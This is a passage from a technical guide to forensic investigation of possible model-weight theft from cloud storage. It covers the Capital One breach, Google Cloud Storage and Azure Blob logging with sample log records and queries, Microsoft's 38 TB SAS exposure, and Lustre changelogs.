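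Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving its systems to the cloud in or around 2015. The OCC also faulted the bank's network security, its controls against data loss and its "dispositioning of alerts", meaning how it decided what to do about them. Internal audit had missed numerous weaknesses, and the board had failed to hold managers to account for some of the weaknesses that audit did raise.

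The OCC's finding about alerts described the bank's cloud operations in general and did not mention any alert about Thompson. It leaves open whether Capital One received a warning of her activity and mishandled it. The order required better processes for detecting sensitive information sent outside the bank, among other changes. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid an $80 million penalty under a separate OCC order, and the regulator has since lifted the requirements, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

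### The copy on Thompson's computer

Thompson had kept the data. Before the search of her home, Waymon Ho, an FBI computer scientist, saw that she had posted on Slack, a messaging service, a list of files from a folder called `aws_dumps`. According to Cassidy, Ho found the folder on Thompson's computer, which was still running, had the screen photographed and began copying the data.

Thompson's files and messages supported the bank's account of the copying. Martini expected the Sync Command to put its files in a directory named after the role, and two of the files Thompson listed on June 26 referred to that role. On July 4 she posted a message asking about a Parquet file that, according to Capital One's logs, the role had copied on March 22.

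A seized copy can also make up for the lack of byte ranges in S3's logs. If investigators found checkpoint shards on a suspect's disk, they could compare them with the originals and measure directly how much of the checkpoint the suspect had.

The copy may not have done much to establish how many people the breach affected. Martini's complaint, signed on the day of the search, already included Capital One's estimates of 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. Krebs on Security reported about 140,000 Social Security numbers the next day, probably too soon for anyone to have analysed a disk that took hours to copy. Capital One still had its original files, so once the logs had identified the ones Thompson copied, it could count the records itself. American Banker later put the number at roughly 144,700. The seized data may have contributed to that increase, or the bank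 may have examined its own files more closely.

Finding a copy of the data on Thompson's computer didn't rule out copies elsewhere. On June 27 she wrote on Slack that she was archiving the data to get it off her server and had to find somewhere to store it. Cassidy reports that she never shared or sold it, but investigators couldn't have established that from the copy on her computer alone.

### The other organizations

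Thompson took data from Capital One and many other organizations. By August 13, about two weeks after the search, prosecutors were telling the court about "more than 30 victim companies", HSToday reported. Capital One had gone to the FBI with its own findings, but many of the others seem to have learned of their losses from law enforcement. When a grand jury indicted Thompson later in August, the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) announced that law enforcement had identified many of the victims and was working to notify them.

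Prosecutors left most of these organizations unnamed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes seven besides Capital One, including a state agency and a public research university, and gives access dates for five:

| Date in 2019 | Organization |
|---|---|
| March 5 | Data and threat protection company |
| March 7 | Digital rights management company |
| March 12 | Provider of call centre technology |
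| March 28 | Provider of technology for higher education |
| April 5 | Telecommunications conglomerate outside the United States |

The dates could have come from the organizations' logs or from files on Thompson's computer. For these victims, the public record has no equivalent of Capital One's statement about the Parquet file, so it doesn't show whether they could trace individual reads. Yet their data may make up most of what she stored. Cassidy says Ho copied enough data to fill several laptops, which is far more than the 30 GB attributed to Capital One.

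Some victims may also have been slow to find the intrusion. Thompson had installed cryptocurrency mining programs on several victims' servers, and prosecutors alleged that the mining continued until at least August 5, a week after her arrest.

### The conviction and sentence

A jury convicted Thompson of seven counts in June 2022, including wire fraud and unlawfully obtaining information from protected computers. It acquitted her of aggravated identity theft and of possessing unauthorized access devices. The verdict is little evidence of how well Capital One's log analysis would withstand a challenge, because the defence didn't dispute that she had obtained the credentials. According to Cassidy, the main question at trial was whether the bank had in effect authorized the access by configuring its firewall as it did.

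Prosecutors asked for seven years in prison, but in October 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced Thompson to time served and five years of probation. An appeals court overturned the sentence in March 2025, with two of the three judges finding it too lenient, CyberScoop reported. Prosecutors again asked for seven years, but Lasnik sentenced her to time served and five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement, plus 250 hours of community service, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*. He also kept the original order to pay $40.7 million in restitution, and Thompson's convictions stand.

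## Google Cloud Storage: data access audit logs and usage logs

Google Cloud Storage, like S3, has two logs that can record object reads, and both are off by default. Data access audit logs, which are part of Google's general audit system, Cloud Audit Logs, usually identify the account behind each request. Usage logs, an older format, record the number of bytes sent but don't identify an account. In 2023 a security company argued that Google's logs couldn't show whether somebody had taken a file or only looked at its properties, and part of that criticism still holds.

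### What Google logs by default

Google has four types of audit log. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* gives their default settings:

| Audit log | Written by default? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admin Activity | Always | Someone changes who may read a bucket |
| System Event | Always | Google's systems start moving a bucket to another location |
| Policy Denied | Yes, but customers can choose not to store it | A security policy blocks a request |
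| Data Access | No, except for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service | Someone downloads a shard |

Admin Activity logs roughly correspond to CloudTrail's management events. If an intruder gave an outside account permission to read a checkpoint bucket, these logs would record the change even if the developer had never logged reads. But Google classes listing a project's buckets as Data Access, so its default logs would not show an intruder listing buckets, as Thompson did at Capital One. AWS's free event history would record that step.

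Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists the operations recorded under each of the three subtypes of Data Access logs. ADMIN_READ covers reading configuration, including listing buckets. DATA_WRITE covers uploads and deletions. DATA_READ covers listing objects, requesting their metadata, downloading them, and reading the source object during a copy. A developer that enabled only DATA_WRITE would know when each checkpoint was uploaded or deleted, but not who downloaded it.

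Customers pay for Data Access logs, which cover every bucket in a project (Google's unit for grouping resources). Google recommends enabling them when possible, but suggests that customers can probably exclude them in development projects. An AI company's development projects may well contain unreleased checkpoints, so the investigator should check the setting for each project.

A search can come back empty even if logging was on. The company may have filtered out Data Access entries to save money, or deleted them at the end of a retention period, which can be 1 to 3,650 days. The investigator may also lack permission to see them. The ordinary Logs Viewer role gives access to Admin Activity entries, but reading Data Access entries in the default log storage requires the Private Logs Viewer role. Google's command-line tool also leaves out entries more than a day old unless the user adds a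 flag.

### A storage.objects.get record, field by field

Google calls the event that covers downloads `storage.objects.get`. The record below, which is invented and shortened, describes copying one shard of the trillion-parameter example to another bucket.

```json
{
  "logName": "projects/example-ai/logs/cloudaudit.googleapis.com%2Fdata_access",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-14T02:17:41.482Z",
  "protoPayload": {
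    "methodName": "storage.objects.get",
    "resourceName": "projects/_/buckets/example-weights/objects/prod/model-00001-of-00400.safetensors",
    "authenticationInfo": {
      "principalEmail": "inference@example-ai.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
      "serviceAccountDelegationInfo": [
        { "firstPartyPrincipal": { "principalEmail": "alice@example.com" } }
      ]
    },
    "authorizationInfo": [
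      { "permission": "storage.objects.get", "granted": true }
    ],
    "requestMetadata": {
      "callerIp": "gce-internal-ip",
      "callerSuppliedUserAgent": "google-cloud-sdk gcloud/550.0.0",
      "requestAttributes": { "time": "2026-11-14T02:17:41.476Z" }
    },
    "metadata": { "destination": "unfamiliar-bucket" }
  }
}
```

The address in `principalEmail` belongs to a service account, an identity for programs that many servers can share, much like an AWS role. The delegation field shows that Alice's account obtained credentials for the service account and acted through it. If several identities had acted through one another, the field would list them in order. On AWS, an investigator would have to search for the log entry that records who obtained the credentials. Someone may also have stolen Alice's credentials. If the program had signed in with a service account key, which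 is a long-lived credential, the record would name the key, which can show which of the account's keys leaked.

According to *AuditLog*, Google Cloud's reference for these fields, Google records the caller's public address if the request came from the internet or from a virtual machine that has one. For a virtual machine without one, Google records the internal address if the machine belongs to the same organization or project as the bucket, and `gce-internal-ip` otherwise. That value hides the address but shows that the request came from a Google virtual machine outside the company. If only the company's own servers should be using the inference account, `gce-internal-ip` is strong evidence that somebody has taken the account's credentials.

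For a request from inside the company, the log can show an internal IP address and the caller's network. In Juniper Networks' *Google Cloud Audit Logs Sample Event Messages*, a sample record of a change to an object has the internal address 10.135.0.42 and names the project that hosts the caller's network. Google fills in the network only when it belongs to the same organization or project as the bucket.

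The user agent suggests the caller used Google's command-line tool, but Google doesn't verify this text. The bucket and object key are in `resourceName`. The value `granted` means the account had permission, and a failed request would have an error code in a separate `status` field. Until June 2025, Google logged only certain kinds of errors, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes*, so older logs may omit some of an intruder's failed attempts.

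The `destination` field is present because this read was half of a copy. Google logs a copy as two entries, one for reading the source and one for writing the new object, and names the receiving bucket in the metadata of the read entry. (The exact format of the value here is a guess.) A project has logs only for its own resources. If the receiving bucket is the thief's, the write entry should therefore be in the thief's project, but the developer still has the read entry. This search in Google's Logs Explorer should find such copies:

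```text
logName="projects/example-ai/logs/cloudaudit.googleapis.com%2Fdata_access"
protoPayload.methodName="storage.objects.get"
protoPayload.resourceName:"buckets/example-weights/objects/prod/"
protoPayload.metadata.destination:*
```

Without the last line, it returns all logged reads of the checkpoint.

When a signed-in user downloads an object through a browser but outside Google Cloud's web console, Google redacts the user's email address and network address from the audit log. The audit log still shows the object and the time, and the usage log, if the company kept one, should have the network address.

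Developers can make their own reads easier to recognise. Since 2023, a program has been able to attach up to four labels, such as a job number, to a request, and Google copies them into the audit record. If a company's model loaders all did this, reads without a label would stand out. A thief who knew the scheme could imitate it, so a plausible job number doesn't prove that a read was legitimate. The labels also work with signed URLs, Google's version of presigned links. A company that put a different label in each link could tell from the record which link somebody had used.

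### Bytes sent, byte ranges and detailed logging

The audit record includes neither the number of bytes sent nor the byte range. Google's field reference lists a `size` among the request attributes, but this is the size of the incoming request, which is small however large the shard is. The attributes can also hold HTTP headers, where a program specifies a byte range. But Google describes the attributes as those it uses to evaluate access conditions, and in Juniper's sample they contain only a time and an empty authentication field.

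An investigator with only these records can count requests but can't tell how much of the checkpoint was read, since 597 entries could come from a full download of one shard or from the same piece being fetched 597 times.

Customers can turn on a more detailed logging mode through an organization policy. According to Google Cloud, this mode adds query, path and request body parameters to the record but leaves out credentials, encryption keys and the object's data. It doesn't add headers, so it probably doesn't capture byte ranges either.

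Detailed logging may, however, help distinguish a download from a metadata request. Google's JSON interface uses one method for both, and a program requests the contents by adding the query parameter `alt=media`. Detailed logging should show whether that parameter was present. Google doesn't mention the parameter by name in its description of the mode and warns that the extra information is occasionally missing, so a developer should test the mode on known downloads before relying on it. Programs that use Google's XML interface don't send the parameter.

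### Usage logs

Usage logs are CSV files that Google delivers to a bucket the customer chooses. Customers enable them one bucket at a time. Google usually creates each file about 15 minutes after the end of the hour it covers, whereas audit entries arrive within seconds. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends audit logs for most purposes, partly because they are easier to work with.

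The usage log's main advantage for an investigator is its `sc_bytes` field, which gives the number of bytes sent in each response. Each line also has the caller's network address, the full URL with its query parameters, the HTTP status, the user agent, the object key and the time taken. Summing the bytes by address and object gives a list of readers much like the one from S3's server access logs. Neither log includes the byte range, and the usage log also lacks S3's field for the object's full size, so the investigator has to get the size from a bucket inventory.

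The list would consist of network addresses, because usage logs have no field for the account. To connect an address to an account, the investigator has to match usage lines with audit records by object, address, user agent and time. A usage line records when Google finished the request, while the audit record's request attributes record when Google received the first byte. If a usage line gives a finishing time of 02:17:41.690 and a duration of 214,000 microseconds, the request began at 02:17:41.476, and the investigator should look for an audit record with that time. With ten requests for the same shard running at once, some pairs will be ambiguous, but matching a whole run of requests to one account is usually enough.

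Usage logs also cover publicly readable objects, which Cloud Audit Logs does not. If an employee accidentally opened a checkpoint bucket to everyone on the internet, or to everyone with a Google account, Data Access logs would show no reads through those permissions. The usage log would record each request's IP address and byte count. If the company hadn't enabled usage logging, the investigator would have only Google's default usage metrics, which show traffic but don't identify readers.

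The Admin Activity log should show when the bucket became public, and so how long the exposure lasted. But it omits permissions set when an object is created, so it may have no record of a shard being made public at upload. A report that identifies publicly accessible objects has been generally available since March 2026 to customers who subscribe to Google's storage analysis service.

### Mitiga's criticism and Google's reply

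Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud break-ins, published its criticism on 1 March 2023. In *Security Advisory*, Marinov (2023) considered an intruder who has taken over an employee's account and uses it to copy files to a bucket in the intruder's own organization. Google logged this as `storage.objects.get`, the same event it used for reading a file, downloading it or viewing its metadata. In ITPro Today's *What Happened in That Cyberattack?*, Marinov said that "you can't really differentiate" between those three actions. Ordinary work can produce thousands or millions of these events. She concluded that an investigator would find it nearly impossible to establish what, if anything, the intruder had stolen.

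Google told Mitiga that it could improve its logging for this kind of investigation but didn't consider the gap a vulnerability. In Help Net Security's *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace*, a spokesperson said that there was "no exfiltration risk" but that Google was examining the gap. Google recommended VPC Service Controls, which can stop data from leaving a defined perimeter, and restrictions on which organizations' resources a company's network can reach. According to The CyberWire's *Mitiga on forensic visibility and the Google Cloud Platform* (2023), the fallback that Mitiga and Google worked out for customers without these protections was to look for unusual times, accounts, addresses and volumes among the read and list events.

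Google was right that this wasn't a vulnerability in the usual sense, since Marinov's intruder already had a working account and didn't bypass any permission check. But the claim that there was no exfiltration risk was too strong. An intruder with valid credentials can take data unless something blocks the transfer, and Google's main recommendations were ways of blocking it. If a company hadn't adopted them, they wouldn't help it find out what it had lost.

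Marinov also overstated part of the case. No storage log can distinguish reading from downloading, because the service sends the same bytes whether the recipient displays them or saves them. The advisory praises AWS for giving each kind of access its own event name, but the caption to its AWS examples lists viewing metadata, downloading and reading all under `GetObject`, with a separate name only for copying. The advisory also doesn't discuss usage logs, which already existed and included byte counts that could have distinguished a download from a metadata request.

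The most serious complaint, about copying, no longer holds according to Google's current documentation. Marinov's examples from early 2023 had no detail beyond the event name, but the read entry for a copy now identifies the receiving bucket. It is unclear when Google added this field. Someone investigating an older incident can check whether the record of a known, legitimate copy from the same period has it. The complaint about metadata still holds for Data Access logs at their ordinary level of detail.

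### Telling inspection from theft

For a private checkpoint, the logs can separate the main kinds of access to this extent:

| What the reader did | Data Access logs | With detailed logging added | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the shards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspected a shard's metadata | Not from a download | Probably | Yes, few bytes sent |
| Downloaded a shard | Not from a metadata request | Probably, but without a byte count | Yes, with a byte count |
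| Copied a shard to another bucket | Yes, with the destination | Yes, with the destination | Perhaps, from the URL |

If an engineer's account made one `storage.objects.get` request for each of the 400 shards, the 400 log entries could come from a script that checked the shards' sizes or from a program that downloaded every shard whole. Usage logs would distinguish the two, because the script would receive at most a few kilobytes per shard and the download would total 2 TB. Without usage logs, hundreds of requests for the same shard within a few minutes would still suggest a download in pieces, since a program has little reason to request the same metadata that often.

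Byte counts don't help with copies, which never pass through the caller's machine, so the investigator has to search for destinations separately. Google's Storage Transfer Service, which runs bulk copies, is also worth checking. Google Cloud's *Storage Transfer Service audit logging* describes the service's own log entries for actions such as starting a job. If a destination bucket isn't in the company's inventory, any record of who read the copy is in another customer's project, and the developer will probably need help from Google or law enforcement to get it.

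## Azure Blob Storage: resource logs and shared access signatures

Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's object store, can log more about each read than S3 or Google Cloud Storage, including the range of bytes requested. But the reader is often harder to identify from its logs, because Azure also accepts shared keys and signed links, which don't identify a person. Microsoft's AI researchers once posted a signed link on a public website, and it gave access to 38 TB of private data.

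### Turning on the logs

Azure calls an object a blob and a bucket a container, and it groups containers into storage accounts. Its activity log, which needs no setup, records management actions, such as assigning a role or replacing a key. Azure records reads of individual blobs in resource logs, which it doesn't collect until the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Each storage account needs its own setting, so an investigator has to check every account that held a copy of the checkpoint.

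The customer chooses which log categories to collect: StorageRead, StorageWrite or StorageDelete. Without StorageRead, the logs show uploads but not downloads. StorageRead alone may miss copies, because Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* lists `CopyBlob` as a write operation.

The setting also determines where the entries go. In Log Analytics, Azure's service for searching logs, they appear in the StorageBlobLogs table. Log Analytics charges by volume, and the example download of 2 TB in 8 MiB pieces would add 238,800 entries, so some companies send the logs to cheaper storage as hourly files instead. According to Microsoft's *Send Azure resource logs to Log Analytics workspaces*, Azure files each entry under the hour it received the entry, which can be later than the hour of the read, so a search of these files should include the hours after the suspected read.

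Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs* explains that Azure generates resource logs for every storage account, but customers can't view them unless they have sent them to a destination. If nobody had created a diagnostic setting before the break-in, the investigator has only sources such as Azure's default metrics, which show traffic but not which blobs it came from.

### A GetBlob record, field by field

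The GetBlob operation returns a blob's contents. This invented, shortened record describes a read of the first 8 MiB of a shard. It uses the field names that Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference* lists for exported files. Log Analytics uses slightly different names.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-14T02:17:41.4760000Z",
  "category": "StorageRead",
  "operationName": "GetBlob",
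  "statusCode": 206,
  "statusText": "Success",
  "callerIpAddress": "203.0.113.45:50122",
  "uri": "https://exampleai.blob.core.windows.net/example-weights/prod/model-00001-of-00400.safetensors",
  "identity": {
    "type": "OAuth",
    "tokenHash": "HASH-OF-LOGIN-TOKEN",
    "requester": {
      "objectId": "aaaaaaaa-0000-1111-2222-bbbbbbbbbbbb",
      "upn": "alice@example.com"
    }
  },
  "properties": {
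    "userAgentHeader": "AzCopy/10.30.0",
    "etag": "0x8DE22F1A7C3B940",
    "lastModifiedTime": "Friday, 13-Nov-26 19:02:55 GMT",
    "responseBodySize": 8388608,
    "downloadRange": "bytes=0-8388607"
  }
}
```

Azure logs metadata requests as `GetBlobProperties`, so the operation name distinguishes them from downloads. Google's ordinary audit records don't make that distinction. Storage accounts with Azure's Data Lake feature can use other operation names, so the investigator should list all the operations in the log before searching for a particular one.

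The `uri` contains the storage account (`exampleai`), the container and the blob name. The caller's address includes a port number, which can change between connections, so the investigator has to remove it before grouping requests by address. The user agent, again supplied by the program itself, is AzCopy, Microsoft's command-line copying tool.

The type `OAuth` means the reader signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. The object ID identifies the account. The `upn` field gives the account's login name, but Azure often omits it for programs and for accounts from other organizations, so Microsoft recommends relying on the object ID.

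As on S3, status 206 marks a partial read. `responseBodySize` gives the number of bytes sent. An interrupted request may have the status "Unknown" or an error such as `SASNetworkError`. According to Microsoft's *Storage Analytics logged operations and status messages*, `SASNetworkError` usually means the client closed the connection early. The client may already have received part of the shard, so a search limited to successful requests can undercount how much data was read.

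Two other fields together show which weights the reader received, even if developers reuse a name such as `latest`. The `etag` changes whenever somebody replaces the blob, and `lastModifiedTime` shows when that last happened.

### Measuring coverage from byte ranges

The `downloadRange` field contains the span of bytes that the reader requested, counting from zero, which neither S3's logs nor Google's ordinary logs include. An investigator can merge the ranges for a shard, count overlapping bytes once and so measure coverage directly. Suppose a reader made these three requests for a 5 GB shard:

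| Request | `downloadRange` | Bytes sent | New bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | `bytes=0-8388607` | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 |
| Second | `bytes=0-8388607` | 8,388,608 | 0 |
| Third | `bytes=16777216-25165823` | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 |

Azure sent 25,165,824 bytes, but only 16,777,216 of them were distinct, which is about 0.34 percent of the shard. The ranges also show that the reader skipped the second piece of the file.

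As with CloudTrail, the shard's full size has to come from an inventory. Microsoft documents the range field for exported files, so a company that uses Log Analytics should run a test download to confirm that the field appears there too.

### Completeness

Microsoft's *Resource logs in Azure Monitor* warns that the logs "aren't completely lossless". Azure repeatedly tries to deliver entries but gives no transactional guarantee, and temporary faults can cause small losses. Microsoft doesn't give a loss rate. A few missing entries would hardly affect the evidence for a download that took 238,800 requests, but they could hide the only read of a small file.

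An older logging system, now called the classic logs, is also off by default and records requests only on a best-effort basis. Microsoft's *Azure Storage analytics logging* says these logs may omit requests in which a shared access signature failed validation.

Azure stores the classic logs in the same storage account they cover, where people can delete them. It can send the newer logs to a different account, and Microsoft recommends keeping them in storage that prevents changes.

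### Logins, account keys and signed links

A record like the one above points to Alice's account, but someone else may have made the request. The investigator can check Entra ID's sign-in log to see where and when somebody signed in as her. Requests made with the same login token also have the same token hash, which can expose a copied token, as an access key ID can on S3.

Account keys give the investigator much less information about who read the checkpoint. Each storage account has two keys, which give access to everything in it and don't expire. Several people and programs may hold the same key, and the record shows only which key the reader used. According to Microsoft's guidance, account keys and shared access signatures provide "no means of auditing individual identities".

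A shared access signature is a link that gives its holder certain permissions until an expiry date. It can cover one blob, a container or a whole storage account. The signature, computed with a key, prevents the holder from changing these terms. Anyone with an account key can create the link on their own computer, so Azure has no record of its creation and can't list existing links. The activity log should show who retrieved the account keys through Azure, which narrows the list of possible creators, but someone could also have copied a key from a configuration file.

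A newer kind of shared access signature, the user delegation signature, uses a temporary key that Azure issues to somebody who has signed in. Azure logs the request for that key as `GetUserDelegationKey`, with the requester's identity. One key can sign any number of links for up to seven days, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, so the entry shows who obtained the key, but not how many links they made or who used them. *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and Shiva P, 2025), Microsoft's guidance for investigators, nevertheless treats the entry as the record of a link's creation.

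| Type in the log | What the record identifies | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| `OAuth` | The account that signed in | Entra ID's sign-in log |
| `AccountKey` | One of two shared keys | Everyone and everything that held the key |
| `SAS` | The signing key and a hash of the signature | Known links and their recipients |
| `DelegationSas` | The temporary key and a hash of the signature | Whoever requested the key |
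| `Anonymous` | No credential | Network address and user agent |

The logged authentication type can be misleading. Azed and colleagues explain that when somebody uses an account key in Storage Explorer, Microsoft's desktop program for browsing storage, the log shows `AccountKey` for the first listings but `SAS` for the downloads that follow. An investigator who looked only at the downloads might search for a leaked link when the intruder actually had the account key and could read everything in the storage account. Sessions that begin with an ordinary login can change to `SAS` in the same way, in which case the earlier entries may identify the user.

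Developers can make user delegation links easier to trace by having the service that issues them put an ID in each link and record the same ID in its own log. The ID connects each read to the person who received the link, though that person could still have passed it on. In February 2026 Microsoft began a public preview of links that work only for one named Entra ID identity, as Microsoft employee ellievail (2026) announced in *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*. To use one of these, a thief would need the recipient's login as well as the link.

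### Grouping reads by signature

Azure doesn't log the signature itself, since anyone who read the log could then use the link. It logs a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the signature. All requests made with the same link have the same hash, whatever address they came from. Azed and colleagues recommend extracting this hash to follow a link across addresses. Their published query covers only user delegation links and leaves the hash out of its results. This version includes the hash and covers every type of credential:

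```text
StorageBlobLogs
| where TimeGenerated between (datetime(2026-11-13) .. datetime(2026-11-16))
| where OperationName == "GetBlob"
| where ObjectKey startswith "/exampleai/example-weights/prod/"
| extend signature = extract(@"SasSignature\((.*?)\)", 1, AuthenticationHash)
| extend address = tostring(split(CallerIpAddress, ":")[0])
| summarize requests = count(),
            bytes_sent = sum(ResponseBodySize),
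            objects = count_distinct(ObjectKey),
            addresses = make_set(address)
  by AuthenticationType, RequesterObjectId, signature, StatusText
```

Suppose four machines used one link to download 100 different shards each. Grouping the log by address gives four readers, each with 59,700 requests and a quarter of the model. Grouping it by signature hash combines these into 238,800 requests covering all 400 shards, so the link was used to download a complete copy. The hash can't show whether one person controlled all four machines or four people had the same link.

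Including `StatusText` keeps failed and interrupted requests in separate rows. One of the guidance's other queries accepts only the status `Success`, so it would miss successful reads through a link, which have the status `SASSuccess`. It also labels every read that didn't come from AzCopy or Storage Explorer as a read through the Azure website, even if a Python program downloaded the checkpoint.

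An investigator who has a copy of a link, perhaps from an email or a code repository, can check whether anyone used it by comparing a hash of its signature with the hashes in the logs. The method that worked in *Unable to replicate the SasSignature SHA256 in Azure Blob diagnostic audit logs* (Hauer, 2025) was to take the text after `sig=` in the link, decode the web escapes (so that `%2B` becomes `+`, for example) and hash the result. Microsoft's field reference describes the logged value as a hash of the whole token, but Hauer tried that and several other combinations without getting a match. The comparison should ignore case, because some tools print hashes in lower case and Microsoft's examples are in capitals.

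If the shared access signature link is missing, its expiry date and permissions may still appear in the logged URL. In Microsoft's sample from the classic logs, Azure masks the signature but leaves both visible.

Companies that use Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud security product, may also have summaries of storage activity, a feature still in preview. Microsoft lists columns for the container, network address, type of credential, number of reads and total bytes sent, but none for blob names or signature hashes, so the summaries, like CloudTrail's aggregated events, are better for noticing a large transfer than for tracing it.

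### The 38 TB that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed

Microsoft's AI research division shared open-source image recognition models on GitHub through a link containing a shared access signature. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data. This data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Anyone with the link could also overwrite and delete files.

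| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | Researchers post a link on GitHub that expires in October 2021 |
| October 6, 2021 | They change the expiry date to October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz reports the exposure to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft revokes the link |
| August 16, 2023 | Microsoft completes its internal investigation |
| September 18, 2023 | Both companies publish their accounts |

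Finding out who had read the private files would have required logs going back almost three years. The signature covers the expiry date, so changing that date in October 2021 produced a new signature, and an investigator would have had to search for two hashes. The hashes would not have distinguished intruders from people downloading the free models, because both used the same link. An investigator could have told them apart by file name, since the public had no reason to open the workstation backups. The log entries for those backups would have included IP addresses and byte counts, but not the readers' names.

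For the first few months, only the classic logs were likely to be available, because Microsoft did not put the current resource logs into public preview until December 2020 (Ternovsky, 2020, *Azure Storage logs*). Any classic logs for the researchers' account were stored in that same account, which the link opened, so anyone with permission to delete files there might have been able to delete the logs.

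Wiz's evidence was its own scan of the storage account, a list of exposed containers and samples of the files. They showed what anyone with the link could read in June 2023. Wiz warned about what attackers could have done, but it didn't claim that anyone else had found the private data, and as an outsider it had no access to Microsoft's logs.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed that Wiz had used the link but didn't say whether anyone else had read the files. It concluded that the incident had exposed no customer data and posed no risk to customers. It cited no access logs, and could have reached its conclusion about customer data just by checking what the files contained. Microsoft advised customers to turn on Azure's storage logs without saying whether logging had been on for this account.

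Microsoft and Wiz also described the exposed data differently. Microsoft wrote that it was unique to two former employees and their workstations, while Wiz counted messages from 359 employees and found passwords to Microsoft services. Microsoft said no other internal services were at risk, but didn't explain how it had ruled out the use of those passwords.

Microsoft might have found the exposure earlier. It regularly scans its public code repositories for leaked credentials, and a scan had detected this link, but Microsoft had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

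## Lustre, IBM Storage Scale and other parallel file systems

Parallel file systems record reads differently from object stores because a program opens a file once and can then read from it many times. Lustre, an open-source system common on supercomputers, keeps its audit log on the metadata server, which handles requests to open files. The storage servers supply the file contents, so the log can show who opened a shard but not how many bytes they read.

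A logged open is therefore weaker evidence than a logged download. A program can open a 5 GB shard, read a few kilobytes at the start to find out which parameters it holds, and close it. The log would look the same if the program had read the whole file. Several other parallel file systems have this limit, although some count the bytes read.

### Lustre's changelog

Lustre calls this log the changelog, and archiving and quota programs also use it to follow changes to files. It stays off until an administrator registers a program to collect the records, as *Distributed Lustre activity tracking* (2015) explains. Lustre's operations manual lists 25 types of record, and four of them, including the one for opening a file, are off by default:

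| Record type | What it records | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| CREAT, UNLNK, RENME and similar | Someone creates, deletes or renames a file | Yes |
| SATTR, TRUNC, MTIME and similar | Someone changes a file or its attributes | Yes |
| CLOSE | Someone closes a file | Yes |
| OPEN | Someone opens a file | No |
| NOPEN | Lustre refuses to open a file | No |
| ATIME | A file's last access time changes | No |
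| GXATR | Someone reads an extra attribute attached to a file | No |

The CLOSE records that Lustre keeps by default probably don't reveal reads. The presentation *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) lists a software change titled "record CLOSE if OPEN was recorded", which suggests that Lustre omits the close after an ordinary read unless OPEN recording is on.

An OPEN record looks like this invented example, which follows the manual's format:

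```text
7 10OPEN 02:17:41.476102233 2026.11.14 0x1 t=[0x200000401:0x2:0x0]
ef=0x7 u=3104:3100 nid=10.20.3.17@o2ib m=r--
```

The `t` field, after the record number, type, time and flags, gives Lustre's internal identifier for the file. User 3104 in group 3100 opened the file from the machine at network address 10.20.3.17, and `m=r--` means it was opened for reading. The record has no file name, but Lustre can convert the identifier to a path while the file exists. If the checkpoint has been deleted, the CREAT record from when it was saved should have both the identifier and the name.

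Lustre merges repeated opens of a file, recording one OPEN per user and group for a given mode until that user has closed the file. It also records only the last CLOSE. According to the manual, which gives the example of a parallel job that opens one file thousands of times, merging hardly affects the audit information. That is true if a user ID belongs to one person. But if hundreds of inference servers share a user ID and one of them has a shard open, a thief who opens the shard under the same ID from another machine may not produce a new record. The manual mentions no exception for opens from different machines.

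An investigator also has to check which machines the changelog covered. Administrators can exempt groups of machines, such as backup servers, whose constant reading would flood the log. They do this by turning off a setting called `audit_mode`, which is on for all machines by default. Each metadata target (a disk volume that holds part of the file system's metadata) also has its own changelog, so a company could be logging file opens on one volume but not another. MARK records, which usually indicate that recording was turned on or off, can help date any gap.

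Lustre deletes changelog records once every registered program has acknowledged them, so by the time an investigation starts, the older ones exist only if a program saved them elsewhere. There is little reason to save records collected to calculate quotas.

Changelog records can also pile up if nobody clears them. *Recent Developments and Lessons from Lustre at the University of Cambridge* (Dawes, 2025) describes this happening at Cambridge, which used the changelog to track quotas. A metadata server began reporting that it couldn't store new records, although its disk had about 1 TB free. The backlog had reached about 400 billion records, and the file system at first wouldn't mount. Staff eventually got it running overnight and cleared the backlog. (Dawes puts the limit in that version of Lustre at 420 billion records, needing about 200 GB. That is half a byte per record, so one of the figures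 must be wrong.) An audit log that failed this way would lack the newest records, and clearing it would remove the old ones. Dawes advises administrators to watch the backlog and turn on garbage collection, which removes programs that have stopped collecting records. This protects the file system but can discard records that nobody has saved.

### Bytes read, by job

Lustre's job statistics can supply the byte counts that the changelog lacks. Clusters usually run work through a scheduler, which gives each job an ID and stores it in an environment variable. When job statistics are on, each client sends this ID to the servers with every operation. Metadata servers count each job's opens, closes and other operations, while storage servers count its reads and add up the bytes. In one of Lustre's samples, a job made 974 reads of 4,096 to 1,048,576 bytes each, totaling 91,530,035 bytes.

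Each of these totals covers everything the job read from one storage volume, without naming the files. An investigator adds up the totals from all the volumes and compares the sum with the changelog. If a job opened all 400 shards of the trillion-parameter example and read 2 TB, it very probably read the whole checkpoint. A total of 4 MB would mean it read only the headers. A total of 2 TB is less conclusive if the job also had a large training dataset open. A low total can also mislead, because a machine may serve repeated reads from its own memory.

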